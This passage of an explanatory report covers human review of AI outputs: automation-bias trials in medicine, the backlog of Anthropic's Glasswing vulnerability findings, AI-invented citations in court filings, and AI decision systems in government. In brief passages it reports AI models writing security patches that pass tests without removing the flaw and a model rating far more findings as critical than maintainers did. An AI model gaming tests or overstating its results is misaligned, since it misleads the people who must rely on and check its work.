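| Afterwards | Repeat the training for new staff and after major updates. Find out why some people have slipped back. | Never, while the tool is in use |

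Penda's figures are a rough guide to what the second stage should achieve. In the first two weeks, clinicians gave a thumbs-down to about 13% of the responses they rated. After Penda adjusted the tool, this fell to between 4% and 7%. Clinicians rated only one response in eight, so a manager would also want to ask those who never rate responses for their views.

The practice cases need to include wrong advice, because training people to use AI does not stop them from accepting its errors, as the Pakistani trial of AI-trained doctors showed. At Penda, more than half of the harmful recommendations from the first version ended up in the final notes. Praising staff only for acting on alerts could make them more likely to accept wrong advice.

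### Measuring whether staff are ready

Attendance at training is easy to record but says little about readiness, since Penda's clinicians had all been trained when they were leaving red alerts unresolved at nearly the same rate as colleagues who couldn't see them. A better measure compares those two groups:

reduction in unresolved alerts = 1 − (rate with alerts shown / rate with alerts hidden)

At Penda this was close to zero in the first month and 1 − 20/40, or 50%, by the end. An institution without a comparison group can use the rate from its own shadow-mode period, as long as the cases and alert thresholds have stayed much the same.

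This measure gives staff credit for following wrong advice, and for clearing an alert by rewording the notes without changing the patient's care. The institution therefore also needs someone to review a sample of serious alerts and judge whether each response was right, whether or not it followed the advice. In the 2026 trial, only 28% of responses were right. Reviewing about 96 alerts would measure this share to within 10 percentage points, but if only 4% of alerts contain bad advice, as in that trial, the sample would include only about four such alerts. Practice cases with planted errors are a quicker way to find out whether staff can spot bad advice.

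Managers should set the required score before launch and apply it to each site and to the weakest tenth of users, as well as to the average. If a site falls short, they should first find out whether people are not seeing the alerts, not reading them, or reading them and disagreeing. Software engineers have to fix alerts that people do not see, and coaching may help with those they do not read. When experienced staff keep disagreeing with an alert, the reviewers should check whether they are right, because the alert's threshold may need to change.

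## Designing human review that catches errors

Institutions often respond to worries about AI errors by having a person make the final decision. That person can prevent harm only by noticing errors, which takes time, independent evidence, skill and the authority to disagree. A nurse with 20 seconds per alert doesn't have enough time. A new caseworker may not know what a correct decision looks like. A clerk who has to justify every disagreement with the system to a manager, but never an agreement, is formally allowed to disagree but discouraged from doing so. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that oversight protects people only if the overseer can exercise it.

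Independent evidence is the easiest of the four to overlook. Verification means checking an AI output against an independent source before acting on it, such as the patient's record for a discharge summary or the applicant's documents for a benefits decision. Rereading the AI's text or reading its explanation is not verification. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) describes a randomised study in which biased AI predictions cut clinicians' accuracy by 9 to 11 percentage points, and adding explanations did not help. According to research cited in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. A link from each statement to the page it came from is therefore probably more useful than a persuasive argument for the conclusion.

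### A time budget for checking

An AI tool that produces drafts saves time only if:

drafting time + checking time + expected repair time < time to do the task unaided

Expected repair time is the share of drafts that the reviewer finds faulty, multiplied by the time it takes to fix one.

Suppose a report takes an hour to write by hand. With AI, the draft takes 24 minutes, which is 60% less time. A full check takes another 24 minutes. One draft in four contains a serious error and the full check finds 80% of these, so staff have to redo one report in five by hand. That adds an average of 12 minutes per report, which brings the total back to an hour and leaves no time saved.

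| | Full check | Short check |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | 24 min | 24 min |
| Checking | 24 min | 8 min |
| Average repair | 12 min | 6 min |
| Total per report | 60 min | 38 min |
| Serious errors that get through, per 100 reports | 5 | 15 |

Suppose a manager has already promised to cut the time per report to 40 minutes. Staff can keep that promise only by shortening the check. In the second column, they spend eight minutes on it and find 40% of the errors. Three times as many errors get through, but the manager sees 22 minutes saved and half as many repairs, so the drafts seem to have improved. All these numbers are invented, but the problem arises wherever an institution records time and repairs without measuring missed errors.

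People seem to check less when checking is more work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI help. They were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when a correction took extra effort.

An institution should therefore measure how long a proper check takes before it promises any savings. It can also speed up the check without letting more errors through. If links to the source documents cut the full check in the example from 24 minutes to 12, each report takes 48 minutes in total.

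### Experiments on automation bias

Even reviewers with time and training miss errors. The doctors in the Pakistani trial reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* had most of what a reviewer needs. They had taken a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes for six written cases, or about 12 minutes each. They could use conventional references and were free to ignore ChatGPT.

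Half of the 44 doctors, chosen at random, received recommendations with planted errors in three of the six cases. Three physicians scored the answers without knowing who had received which advice. The average score was 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points, with a plausible range of 8.3 to 19.7. Doctors put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

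These averages include the three cases in which the advice was sound. If both groups did equally well on those, the planted errors lowered scores on the flawed cases by about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the drop was probably larger among doctors who read the advice.

Untrained doctors might have done worse, but training alone was clearly not enough. The trial had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether doctors did worse with flawed advice than they would have with none.

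Time pressure can make reviewers' errors larger when they follow wrong AI advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task with an AI's estimates at least two weeks later. They had limited time for half of the images. The AI made them more accurate overall, but wrong advice overturned a correct judgement at a rate of about 7%, within the 6–11% range of earlier medical studies. This did not happen more often under time pressure, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth.

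Researchers measure how far people move towards advice with a simple ratio:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates 40%, the AI suggests 60% and the final answer is 50%, the weight on the AI's advice is 0.5. In earlier research, people typically moved about 30% of the way towards advice. The experts in Rosbach and colleagues' study gave the AI's estimate nearly as much weight as their own. Averaging two good estimates is sensible and probably explains much of the improvement, but it is a poor way to catch errors. If the true figure in the example was 40%, the final answer still contains half of the AI's error.

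More experienced pathologists relied less on the AI, but experience doesn't protect against every kind of error. In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than beginners. But *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* reports that experts were as susceptible as everyone else when the AI wrongly downgraded a finding they had read correctly. Reviewers may need particular help with findings the AI has dismissed, because nothing on the screen draws attention to them.

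### Reviewers also reject good advice

Reviewers can also fail by overruling an AI that is right. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports that about 75% of studies on the subject have found algorithm aversion, a tendency to distrust a machine's advice even after hearing that it is more accurate. This aversion is strongest among highly trained experts. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), a chatbot outscored doctors by 16 points, but giving doctors access to it barely improved their scores. Algorithm aversion may help explain that result. Penda's clinicians likewise followed only a fifth of their red alerts in full, although reviewers had judged most of the advice sound.

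Reviewers can also come to accept fewer of a system's recommendations over time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2018 study of judges in Kentucky, who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back to their earlier habits. Some rejection is reasonable, particularly after frequent false alarms. A manager can't judge a review by how often staff disagree with the system, because a low rate may mean that the AI is good or that nobody is checking, and a high rate may mean careful review or stubbornness.

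### When findings arrive faster than people can handle them

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which uses its AI models to find security flaws in software. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports an analysis by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck. By 2 November the project had 37,966 findings. Its public register listed 7,349 of them, or 5,276 without duplicates and withdrawn entries. Of these 5,276, Anthropic had reported 4,866 to the software's maintainers and had yet to report another 193. Only 217 were marked as fixed.

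The true number of fixes is higher. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the analysis with Anthropic's dashboard, which counts 629 flaws that maintainers have patched, whether or not they replied to the report. That is 12% of the 5,087 flaws the dashboard lists as reported.

Two queues have built up, the first for human review. According to Anthropic (2026), outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 findings by 2 November and confirmed 94.2% as real. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) puts the number reviewed by 26 August at 5,008, so the firms were reviewing about 20 a day. New findings were arriving at about 215 a day, judging by the September and November totals in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). At 20 a day, reviewing the rest would take about four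 years even if the models found nothing more.

The second queue is for repair. In May, Openwall (2026) quoted the dashboard as listing 1,596 reported flaws and 97 patched, which left 1,499 waiting. By November, the queue had nearly tripled to 4,458, even though the share of flaws patched had doubled.

In a long queue, a dangerous flaw can sit behind hundreds of trivial ones. Sorting by severity gives maintainers little help in choosing where to start if nearly every finding is rated severe. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings as critical or high, while maintainers put the figure at 51.3%. Findings also go out of date. Between September and November, the number of duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670, which VulnCheck attributes to other people finding the flaws first.

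To bypass its review queue, Anthropic sent 3,225 findings straight to maintainers, some of whom had asked for unreviewed reports. This moved the checking to people who were already busy. Maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had published 34 of the reports they received. They had rejected 19, rated six as low severity, and not yet assessed the other nine.

VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, so it has an interest in a critical verdict. Hundreds of real flaws have been fixed. VulnCheck credits Anthropic with finding 442 published flaws and knows of attacks using only two of them. So far the queue has mostly taken up labour, though known flaws remain a risk while they wait to be patched.

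Using AI to repair vulnerabilities would not simply clear the backlog of repairs. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two 2026 models to patch six complex vulnerabilities. The models often fixed only some of the vulnerable code or added code that passed the tests without removing the cause. Newer models may do better, but somebody still has to check each patch.

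A better remedy is to let the people doing the work control how much arrives. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) describes a service that sends unreviewed reports only to projects that sign up, and is meant for projects already keeping up with verified reports. Before launch, a hospital or agency can likewise compare the number of cases a tool will flag with the number its staff can examine. If the tool will flag 60 cases a day and staff can examine 40, the queue grows by 20 a day until somebody raises the threshold, adds reviewers or decides which findings to leave unexamined. That decision should be explicit, because otherwise the cases left unexamined will be whichever ones happen to be at the bottom of the pile.

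### Comparing the remedies

A common proposal is to have reviewers decide before they see the AI's answer, so that they cannot anchor on it. *Trusting the Tool* cites research showing that this reduces over-reliance, but whether it makes decisions more accurate is less clear. Quantified Health's *AI as teammate in medical diagnosis* (2025) describes a trial in which doctors scored 85% when they saw the AI's analysis first, 82% when they judged first and 75% without AI. The AI alone scored 87%, and the differences among the three results involving AI could have been due to chance. When doctors went first, the AI was also given their diagnosis and its analysis shifted towards it, so it was no longer an independent check. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 52 clinical studies and found more benefit when clinicians looked at the case and the AI's output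 together.

Judging first also uses up the time the AI would save, because the reviewer does the task unaided. It makes most sense where a judgement takes seconds, where a miss could be fatal, or where a trainee needs the practice.

An institution can measure how well a review works by planting test errors. If a reviewer catches 30 of 40, the catch rate is about 75%, give or take 13 points. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, and somebody has to remove any that the reviewer misses before they affect a case. The Pakistani trial used planted errors only to measure doctors' performance, so it is not evidence that reviewers stay more alert when they expect a test, though that is plausible.

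Sampling by risk focuses review on the drafts most likely to contain errors. Suppose an office produces 100 drafts a day. Twenty are complex, with errors in 30%, and 80 are routine, with errors in 2%, for an average of 7.6 errors a day. A reviewer has 200 minutes a day to check them. Spending two minutes on every draft might catch a fifth of the errors and miss 6.1. Spending ten minutes on each complex draft, and none on the routine ones, might catch 80% of the errors in the complex drafts and miss 2.8 overall, including the 1.6 in routine drafts.

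An office that reviews drafts by risk has to know which ones are risky. Gans argues that an AI's weak spots are hard to see from outside, so the office should also check a few routine drafts at random. The best evidence for reviewing by risk is the Swedish breast-screening trial, in which AI decided which mammograms needed two readers. Radiologists had much less to read and found more cancers.

AI can also check human readers' work. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* describes an arrangement in which two people read each mammogram as usual, and a third person rereads it if both clear it but the AI flags it. In routine practice, this found 0.7 to 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women, with few extra recalls. The AI cannot bias the first two readers because they have already decided, and it adds work only when it flags a mammogram they both cleared. The same review describes a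 simulation on more than 280,000 mammograms in which the AI served as second reader, and a second person read only the mammograms on which the AI and the first reader disagreed. This cut second human readings by up to 87% while maintaining performance, but the simulated readings did not affect anyone's care.

A second checker helps by catching errors the first one misses. If each independently misses 20% of errors, only 4% get past both, but if they miss the same errors, the second adds nothing. Shared mistakes are a particular danger when one language model checks another that learned from similar text. A person and an image-reading system are more likely to make different mistakes.

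Fully automating low-risk cases frees the most time but also requires the most evidence beforehand. Medical Economics cites a 2023 trial in which patients with type 2 diabetes used a voice-based AI to adjust their insulin. They reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. That task is narrow, and blood sugar readings soon show whether a dose is wrong. Automation is harder to justify where a mistake can go unnoticed, such as when a system wrongly labels a scan as normal.

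Before automating a group of cases, an institution can check a random sample of them. If staff find no errors in 300 cases, they can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 1% (3/300). Whether 1% is acceptable depends on how much harm an error would do.

### When human review adds errors

As models improve, human reviewers may introduce more errors than they correct. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an August 2026 essay in the medical journal *JAMA*, argues that this is likely in medicine. It cites a pooled analysis of 106 experiments, in which people working with AI did better than people alone when people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

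Simple arithmetic shows how this can happen. Let e be the AI's error rate, c the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and w the share of its correct answers that the reviewer wrongly changes. Then:

error rate after review = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

Suppose a reviewer corrects half of the errors and spoils 5% of the correct answers. If the AI is wrong in 20 cases out of 100, the reviewer fixes ten and spoils four, so errors fall from 20 to 14. If a better model is wrong in only four cases, the same reviewer fixes two and spoils about five, so errors rise from four to nearly seven. Review stops helping once the AI's error rate falls below:

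w / (c + w) = 0.05 / 0.55 ≈ 9%

The objection is sound in principle, and an institution that upgrades its model cannot assume that its old review still helps. It is less certain how often medicine has reached the point where human review no longer helps. Most of the essay's evidence comes from simulated cases, as its authors acknowledge. Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI has boomed* (2026) reports that nearly half of more than 500 medical AI studies used exam-style questions. Two of the essay's four authors also have financial interests in AI companies, according to Medical Economics. *Human AI collaboration lifts diagnostic decisions* also describes a 2025 study in which doctors' input improved AI models' diagnoses of complex cases.

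In Liu and colleagues' review, AI improved clinicians' performance, but the teams rarely achieved the full benefit of combining the two. A hospital that now relies on doctors alone may therefore gain from giving them AI, even if the AI alone would score higher on a test.

Requiring a colleague to confirm each change could also improve review. If this cut the share of spoiled answers from 5% to 1%, the reviewer in the example would lower the better model's errors from four to three. An institution can measure whether its own review helps by keeping the AI's original answer alongside the reviewer's final one and having an expert establish the right answer for a random sample. If review is adding errors to one kind of case, the institution can stop reviewing every case of that kind and spend the time on riskier ones. It still needs to check a sample of the cases it no longer routinely reviews,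 because an update could raise the AI's error rate to a level where review helps again.

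## Making sure the check is done: lawyers and courts

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury case against an airline, two New York lawyers filed a brief that cited at least six court decisions that did not exist. They had used ChatGPT for research, and said their subscription to a legal database gave them little access to federal cases. When the court and the airline's lawyers questioned the citations, the two stood by them and submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also invented. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made the lawyers write to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

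Courts have found more false citations every year since that case, though other lawyers should have found the mistake easy to avoid. The case became famous, anyone with a legal database can check whether a decision exists, and professional rules already made the lawyer who signs a filing responsible for its contents.

### How many cases courts have found

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. The Volokh Conspiracy's *"AI Hallucination Cases," from Courts All Over the World* (2025) put the total at 87 on 18 May 2025. A year later, Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* listed 1,455. By 10 October 2026 the total was 2,184, according to Vaquill, a legal data company that downloaded and analysed the list. Charlotin was by then adding about five cases a day, some of them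 older decisions he had only just found.

Of the 2,184 cases, 1,492 were in the United States. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of these and lawyers for 587. US cases involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, then reached 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

These figures don't measure how often AI-assisted filings contain false citations, because nobody knows how many filings are AI-assisted. If AI use grew faster than the number of recorded cases, the error rate may have fallen. The database also leaves out errors that nobody noticed, and courts and opposing lawyers probably look for errors more now than in 2023. Some entries record only a warning, and in a few the court never confirmed that anyone had used AI.

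### Who gets caught

Most known cases involve lawyers who practise alone or in small firms. *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, by the Stanford researcher Pfefferkorn, examined 114 US cases involving lawyers up to October 2025. Of the 129 firms and offices involved, half were lawyers practising alone and another 40% were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers. One lawyer was caught four times in 30 days. Lawyers in small practices often have heavy caseloads and little support, but such practices also dominate the profession, so their share of the cases is not evidence that their lawyers are more careless.

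Sullivan & Cromwell, one of Wall Street's best-known firms, had far more resources. On 9 April 2026 it filed an emergency motion in the bankruptcy of Prince Global Holdings. Nine days later Andrew Dietderich, a partner, wrote to the judge to apologise for false citations and misquoted decisions, some of which AI had invented. Wilbur (2026) reports in *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI-generated errors* that the firm attached dozens of corrections.

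Sullivan & Cromwell's office manual required lawyers to check every AI-generated citation independently, and lawyers could use AI only after completing two training modules that told them to "trust nothing and verify everything", according to Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case*. Whoever prepared the motion did not follow the policy. The firm's ordinary citation review should have caught the errors, but it missed them, along with others that people had apparently made by hand, so it would have been unreliable even if nobody had used AI.

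Sullivan & Cromwell tracked who had finished the training. A similar record for each citation would have let the partner see, before filing, whether anybody had checked it.

Boies Schiller Flexner, the opposing firm, found the errors. Earlier that year, its own lawyers had failed to catch AI-invented content that a lawyer at another firm had put into their joint filing against Amazon.

Even a lawyer with expertise in AI policy may not check a filing properly. In Delaware, a lawyer at Richards, Layton & Finger who chaired the firm's AI subcommittee learned that his filing cited real decisions but included quotations that did not exist. His correction removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of what the judges had decided. Brinsa notes in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that the firm had written an AI policy and trained over 200 staff. The lawyer had to pay $2,500, but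 the court did not penalise the firm.

### Errors in judges' own orders

Court staff have made the same mistakes. In 2025 two US federal judges, Henry Wingate and Julien Neals, withdrew orders after lawyers pointed out errors in them. The orders misquoted state law, mentioned people who were not in the case and attributed invented quotations to defendants, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use*.

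One of Wingate's law clerks had used the AI search tool Perplexity to help draft an order, and the court published an early draft that had skipped the usual review. In Neals's office, an intern had used ChatGPT for research, against office policy. Particle News' *Federal Judges Admit Staff Used AI in Error-Filled Orders, Pledge New Safeguards* reports that Neals then issued a written ban on AI and added several levels of review. Wingate now requires a second clerk to review every draft, with printed copies of all the cited cases attached.

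An error in a court order can do more harm than one in a brief, because the order binds the parties, and other lawyers may cite it. In both cases, the parties' lawyers caught the errors.

### The work that lawyers underestimated

Looking up a case shows that it exists, but not that it supports the argument. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) sorted the false citations found in court filings into five types. They planted examples in extracts from real briefs and tested whether AI models could find them.

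| Error | How to find it | Share that GPT-5 found |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | Look up the citation | More than 80% |
| The name and the citation belong to different cases | Look up the citation and compare the names | More than 80% |
| The page number is wrong | Open the cited page | 53% |
| The quotation is altered | Search the decision for the exact words | 95% |
| The decision does not support the claim | Read the relevant part of the decision | 83% |

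Suppose a brief cites 20 cases. If looking up a case takes one minute, a lawyer can confirm in 20 minutes that they all exist. If reading the relevant part of a decision and comparing it with the brief takes 15 minutes, doing this for all 20 takes five hours. These times are invented, but a manager who expects the lawyer to read and compare the cases, and allows only enough time to look them up, has left out most of the work.

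AI can also increase the amount of checking needed. Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 drafting tasks to eight versions of ChatGPT. Newer versions cited more cases per document, and the cases were often less famous and so harder to verify. About 25% of citations were false with early versions, 1.23% with a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, and 6.57% with GPT-5.1, from late 2025. Current models may do better, but the rate has not fallen steadily. These figures include only the first two types of error in the table.

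If each citation has the same chance r of being false, the chance that a brief with n citations contains at least one false citation is:

1 − (1 − r)^n

The chance that a brief with 20 citations contains at least one false one is about 74% at GPT-5.1's rate and 22% at the GPT-4o rate. Both figures are probably somewhat too high, because errors tend to cluster in the same documents. At the lower rate, nearly four briefs in five contain no false citation. A lawyer could check several in a row, find nothing and decide that checking is a waste of time, which makes automation bias more likely.

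Lawyers also have to check work they did not write. In *Reddy v. Saroya*, a Canadian appeal court held a lawyer responsible for false citations in a document drafted by an outside contractor, although the lawyer had banned AI at the firm. Checking is harder when drafts arrive late. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which a judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules and fined two of them $3,000. The judge did not fine the third, who had received the brief at the last minute and accepted responsibility anyway. A firm that works with outside lawyers therefore needs a draft deadline that leaves time to read the cited cases.

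### Specialised research tools

Some lawyers have tried to avoid the problem by using AI products made for legal research, which search real legal documents before answering. A 2025 Stanford study by Magesh and colleagues found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of these products' answers, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). The study tested older versions of products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, so its figures may not apply to the current versions. The Stanford figures also can't be compared with the ChatGPT rates above, because they include wrong answers and answers whose sources did not support them, as well as invented cases.

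Liu and colleagues' newer tests cover general AI models, not the specialised products, but court records show that lawyers using these products still get caught. In April 2026 a US appeals court dealt with a lawyer who had used CoCounsel, a Thomson Reuters product, and warned that the risk remains even with tools from trusted legal suppliers. Charlotin's database includes 117 US lawyers' cases that name a tool, and Vaquill counts 30 to 40 of them as involving products sold to lawyers.

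A firm testing such a product should record how often the product cites a real case that does not support its answer, because checking that the case exists won't reveal this error.

### Which responses work

Nobody has run a controlled test of fines, disclosure rules or training for lawyers, so the evidence comes mainly from what happened after courts and firms tried them.

Courts have relied mainly on fines. Of the 587 US entries involving lawyers, 158 list a dollar amount, and the median is $3,000. Some of these amounts are payments of the other side's legal costs. The number of cases kept rising, and some judges increased the penalties because lighter ones had not worked. Fines have not solved the problem, but there might have been even more cases without them.

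Penalties also vary a good deal. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes an appeal in which the majority only reminded a lawyer to take care, while a dissenting judge wanted sanctions for an "astonishing number" of false citations.

Fines may do more to influence what lawyers do after someone finds an error. In two 2026 cases, appeals courts wrote that they would probably or possibly have imposed lighter penalties if the lawyers had been more open. An Oregon court treated it as a cover-up when fake cases were deleted but the legal claims they had supported were kept. That case led to the largest US penalty for a lawyer in the database, about $110,000. Firms should therefore decide in advance who will check a disputed citation and tell the court.

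Other courts require people to disclose their use of AI or certify that they have checked the result. Florida changed its rules to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately. Ropes & Gray, a law firm that tracks such orders, describes a judge who made a self-represented man name the AI tool in future filings, highlight the passages it wrote, and swear that they were accurate.

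A certificate might prompt a busy lawyer to check, but nobody has shown that it reduces errors. A lawyer who trusts the tool can sign in good faith without reading anything, and Pfefferkorn expects some to do so. One federal appeals court considered a certification rule for its whole circuit and decided against it.

The evidence for training orders is no better. One judge fined a lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course on AI in legal practice, according to AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). Sullivan & Cromwell and Richards Layton had already trained their staff. Such courses may still prevent some errors, but the database would not show this because lawyers who learn to check their citations do not appear in it.

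The same applies to bans. The Canadian lawyer's firm and Neals's office both had rules against using AI. ComplexDiscovery describes another firm that banned AI drafting and reminded staff of the ban every year, but still filed a brief with false citations. The court struck out the whole brief and referred the matter to a disciplinary body. Cases like these show that bans can fail, but they don't show how often bans work.

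Citation-checking software has been tested more directly, though in experiments and not in law firms. In Liu and colleagues' main test, GPT-5 with access to search tools found 84% of the planted errors, but only 41% of its warnings were correct. Claude Opus 4.8, running in the coding tool Claude Code, found 63%, and 76% of its warnings were correct. For every 100 planted errors, that works out at:

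| | Errors found | Errors missed | False warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84 | 16 | About 122 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63 | 37 | About 20 |

Half of the brief extracts contained planted errors. Ordinary briefs contain fewer errors, so a larger share of the warnings would be false. Many of the false warnings arose because the free database the models searched is incomplete. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model, flagged 66% of the genuine citations it could not find there. A law firm with a commercial database could probably do better, as could newer models.

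Software can help find errors in a brief, but a lawyer cannot treat a clean result as proof that the brief is accurate. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) found that AI checkers sometimes accept a citation that gives the right case but the wrong page.

Judge Wingate's rule on printed copies is promising because it leaves evidence that somebody at least obtained each case. A law firm could also have the checker save the relevant page of each decision with the supporting passage highlighted. The supervising lawyer could then open a few to see whether the checker did the work properly. This cannot replace the full check, because if two of 20 citations are false and the supervisor opens five at random, the chance of seeing a false one is only about 45%. Nobody has yet measured whether a rule like this reduces errors, but a firm could test it with planted errors, as long as it removes them before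 filing.

### Harm to clients and opponents

A client can lose a lawyer, or even a case, because of an error the client had no way to spot. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a judge in a Massachusetts insurance dispute barred a lawyer from representing the plaintiffs after he relied on false citations in three filings. In New York, a judge imposed sanctions that ended a case. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that the judge later ordered the lawyer responsible to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations.

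Most clients probably suffer less than this. Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers win despite false citations because they are right about the main issue. But the known cases include criminal prosecutions and disputes over parental rights, where a badly supported argument could do lasting damage. There is no reliable count of clients who lost because of AI errors.

The opposing side also pays for checking. In *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two-Way Street*, Barago (2026) argues that lawyers can no longer assume that the cases their opponents cite are real. A false citation can take longer to check than a genuine one, because a lawyer has to search several databases before concluding that the case does not exist. The opposing client will probably pay for this time unless the court orders the careless lawyer to do so.

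### Does AI widen access to legal help?

Many people who represent themselves cannot afford a lawyer, so without AI they may not bring a claim at all. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) studied US federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. The share in which at least one party had no lawyer was steady at about 11% for years, then rose to 16.8% in the 2025 financial year. The number of such cases rose from an average of about 23,000 a year to 41,490. In a random sample of complaints, the documents that start a case, the share containing AI-written text rose from 1% in 2023 to 18% in early 2026.

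People representing themselves still win less than 1% of the cases that finish within six months, but settlements in those cases rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900, and from 20% to 23% of outcomes. If AI made these extra claims possible, several hundred more people a quarter may be getting something by going to court. But Shah and Levy could not establish that AI caused the increase, and they do not report what the settlements were worth. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that the findings hint at a benefit that Shah and Levy do not claim.

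*The New Pro Se* (2026) is less encouraging. It found that among complaints filed by people representing themselves, courts dismissed 61.1% of those that appeared to be written with AI and 53.6% of the others. AI users were also no more likely to win. They were more often filing for the first time, so they may have had less experience or weaker claims to begin with.

The extra cases also take up court time. By the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases were generating more than two and a half times as many docket entries (filings, orders and other recorded events) per court in their first six months as they did before AI. People who rely on false citations can owe money too. Bloomberg Law's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* describes a ruling against one self-represented person for more than $66,000.

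Lawyers make mistakes without AI too. Liu and colleagues' software found more than ten citation mistakes in appeal briefs filed before 2022, and Sullivan & Cromwell's motion contained mistakes made by hand. The mistakes in the older briefs were typing errors, but an invented case can mislead a judge about what the law is. Invented citations existed before chatbots but were rare. No study cited here compares the overall error rates of filings written with and without AI, so AI might reduce some kinds of mistake while adding others.

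Law firms also face pressure to use AI. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* reports that a British legal taskforce has warned that lawyers could become liable for failing to use it. A firm that checks its citations properly can still research and draft faster with AI, but its savings estimate has to account for the hours spent reading the cases.

People without a lawyer often cannot do that check. In the US, commercial legal databases can charge up to $100 per search, and the free ones have gaps. Canada has a free national database, CanLII, with nearly complete coverage of judgments since 2001. One Canadian tribunal has said that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search". A similar service in the US would let more people catch invented cases before filing, though they might still need help understanding whether a real case supports their claim.

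## Scaling up and cutting staff in government

A false citation in a court filing affects one case, and an opposing lawyer often finds it. When a government agency uses an AI system for all of its decisions, the same kind of error can affect thousands of people a month, most of whom have no lawyer. The danger is greatest when the agency also cuts the staff who would have noticed or corrected the errors.

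### Why scale changes the harm

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a benefits agency tries an AI system on 500 decisions a month. The system gets 4% of them wrong, half of the people affected appeal, and staff can hear 100 appeals a month. The agency then extends the system to all 20,000 of its monthly decisions.

| Each month | Pilot | All cases | All cases, appeals staff cut by 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
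| Wrong decisions | 20 | 800 | 800 |
| Appeals | 10 | 400 | 400 |
| Appeals staff can hear | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| Growth of the queue | 0 | 300 | 340 |

The error rate is 4% in every column, so a manager who watches only that figure sees no change. But after a year with fewer appeals staff, 4,080 people are waiting, and a new appeal will take more than five years to reach the front of the queue. Another 400 people a month never appeal, so nobody corrects the decisions in their cases.

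The queue starts to grow once the number of decisions a month exceeds:

appeals staff can hear / (error rate × share of wronged people who appeal)

In the example, the limit is 100 / (0.04 × 0.5), or 5,000 decisions a month. The staff cut lowers it to 3,000. Appeals against correct decisions would lower both limits.

### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency started using MiDAS, a $47 million system that could find people guilty of benefit fraud and collect the money without staff reviewing the case. MiDAS was rule-based automation, not modern AI. *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes how it worked and calls it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence."

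When an employer's wage records did not match a person's claim, MiDAS sent that person a questionnaire. People who dealt with the agency online had 10 days to answer, and those who used paper had 14. The software could not determine intent, but it recorded deliberate fraud if the person did not answer. It did the same for certain multiple-choice answers, even if the person also said the mistake was unintentional.

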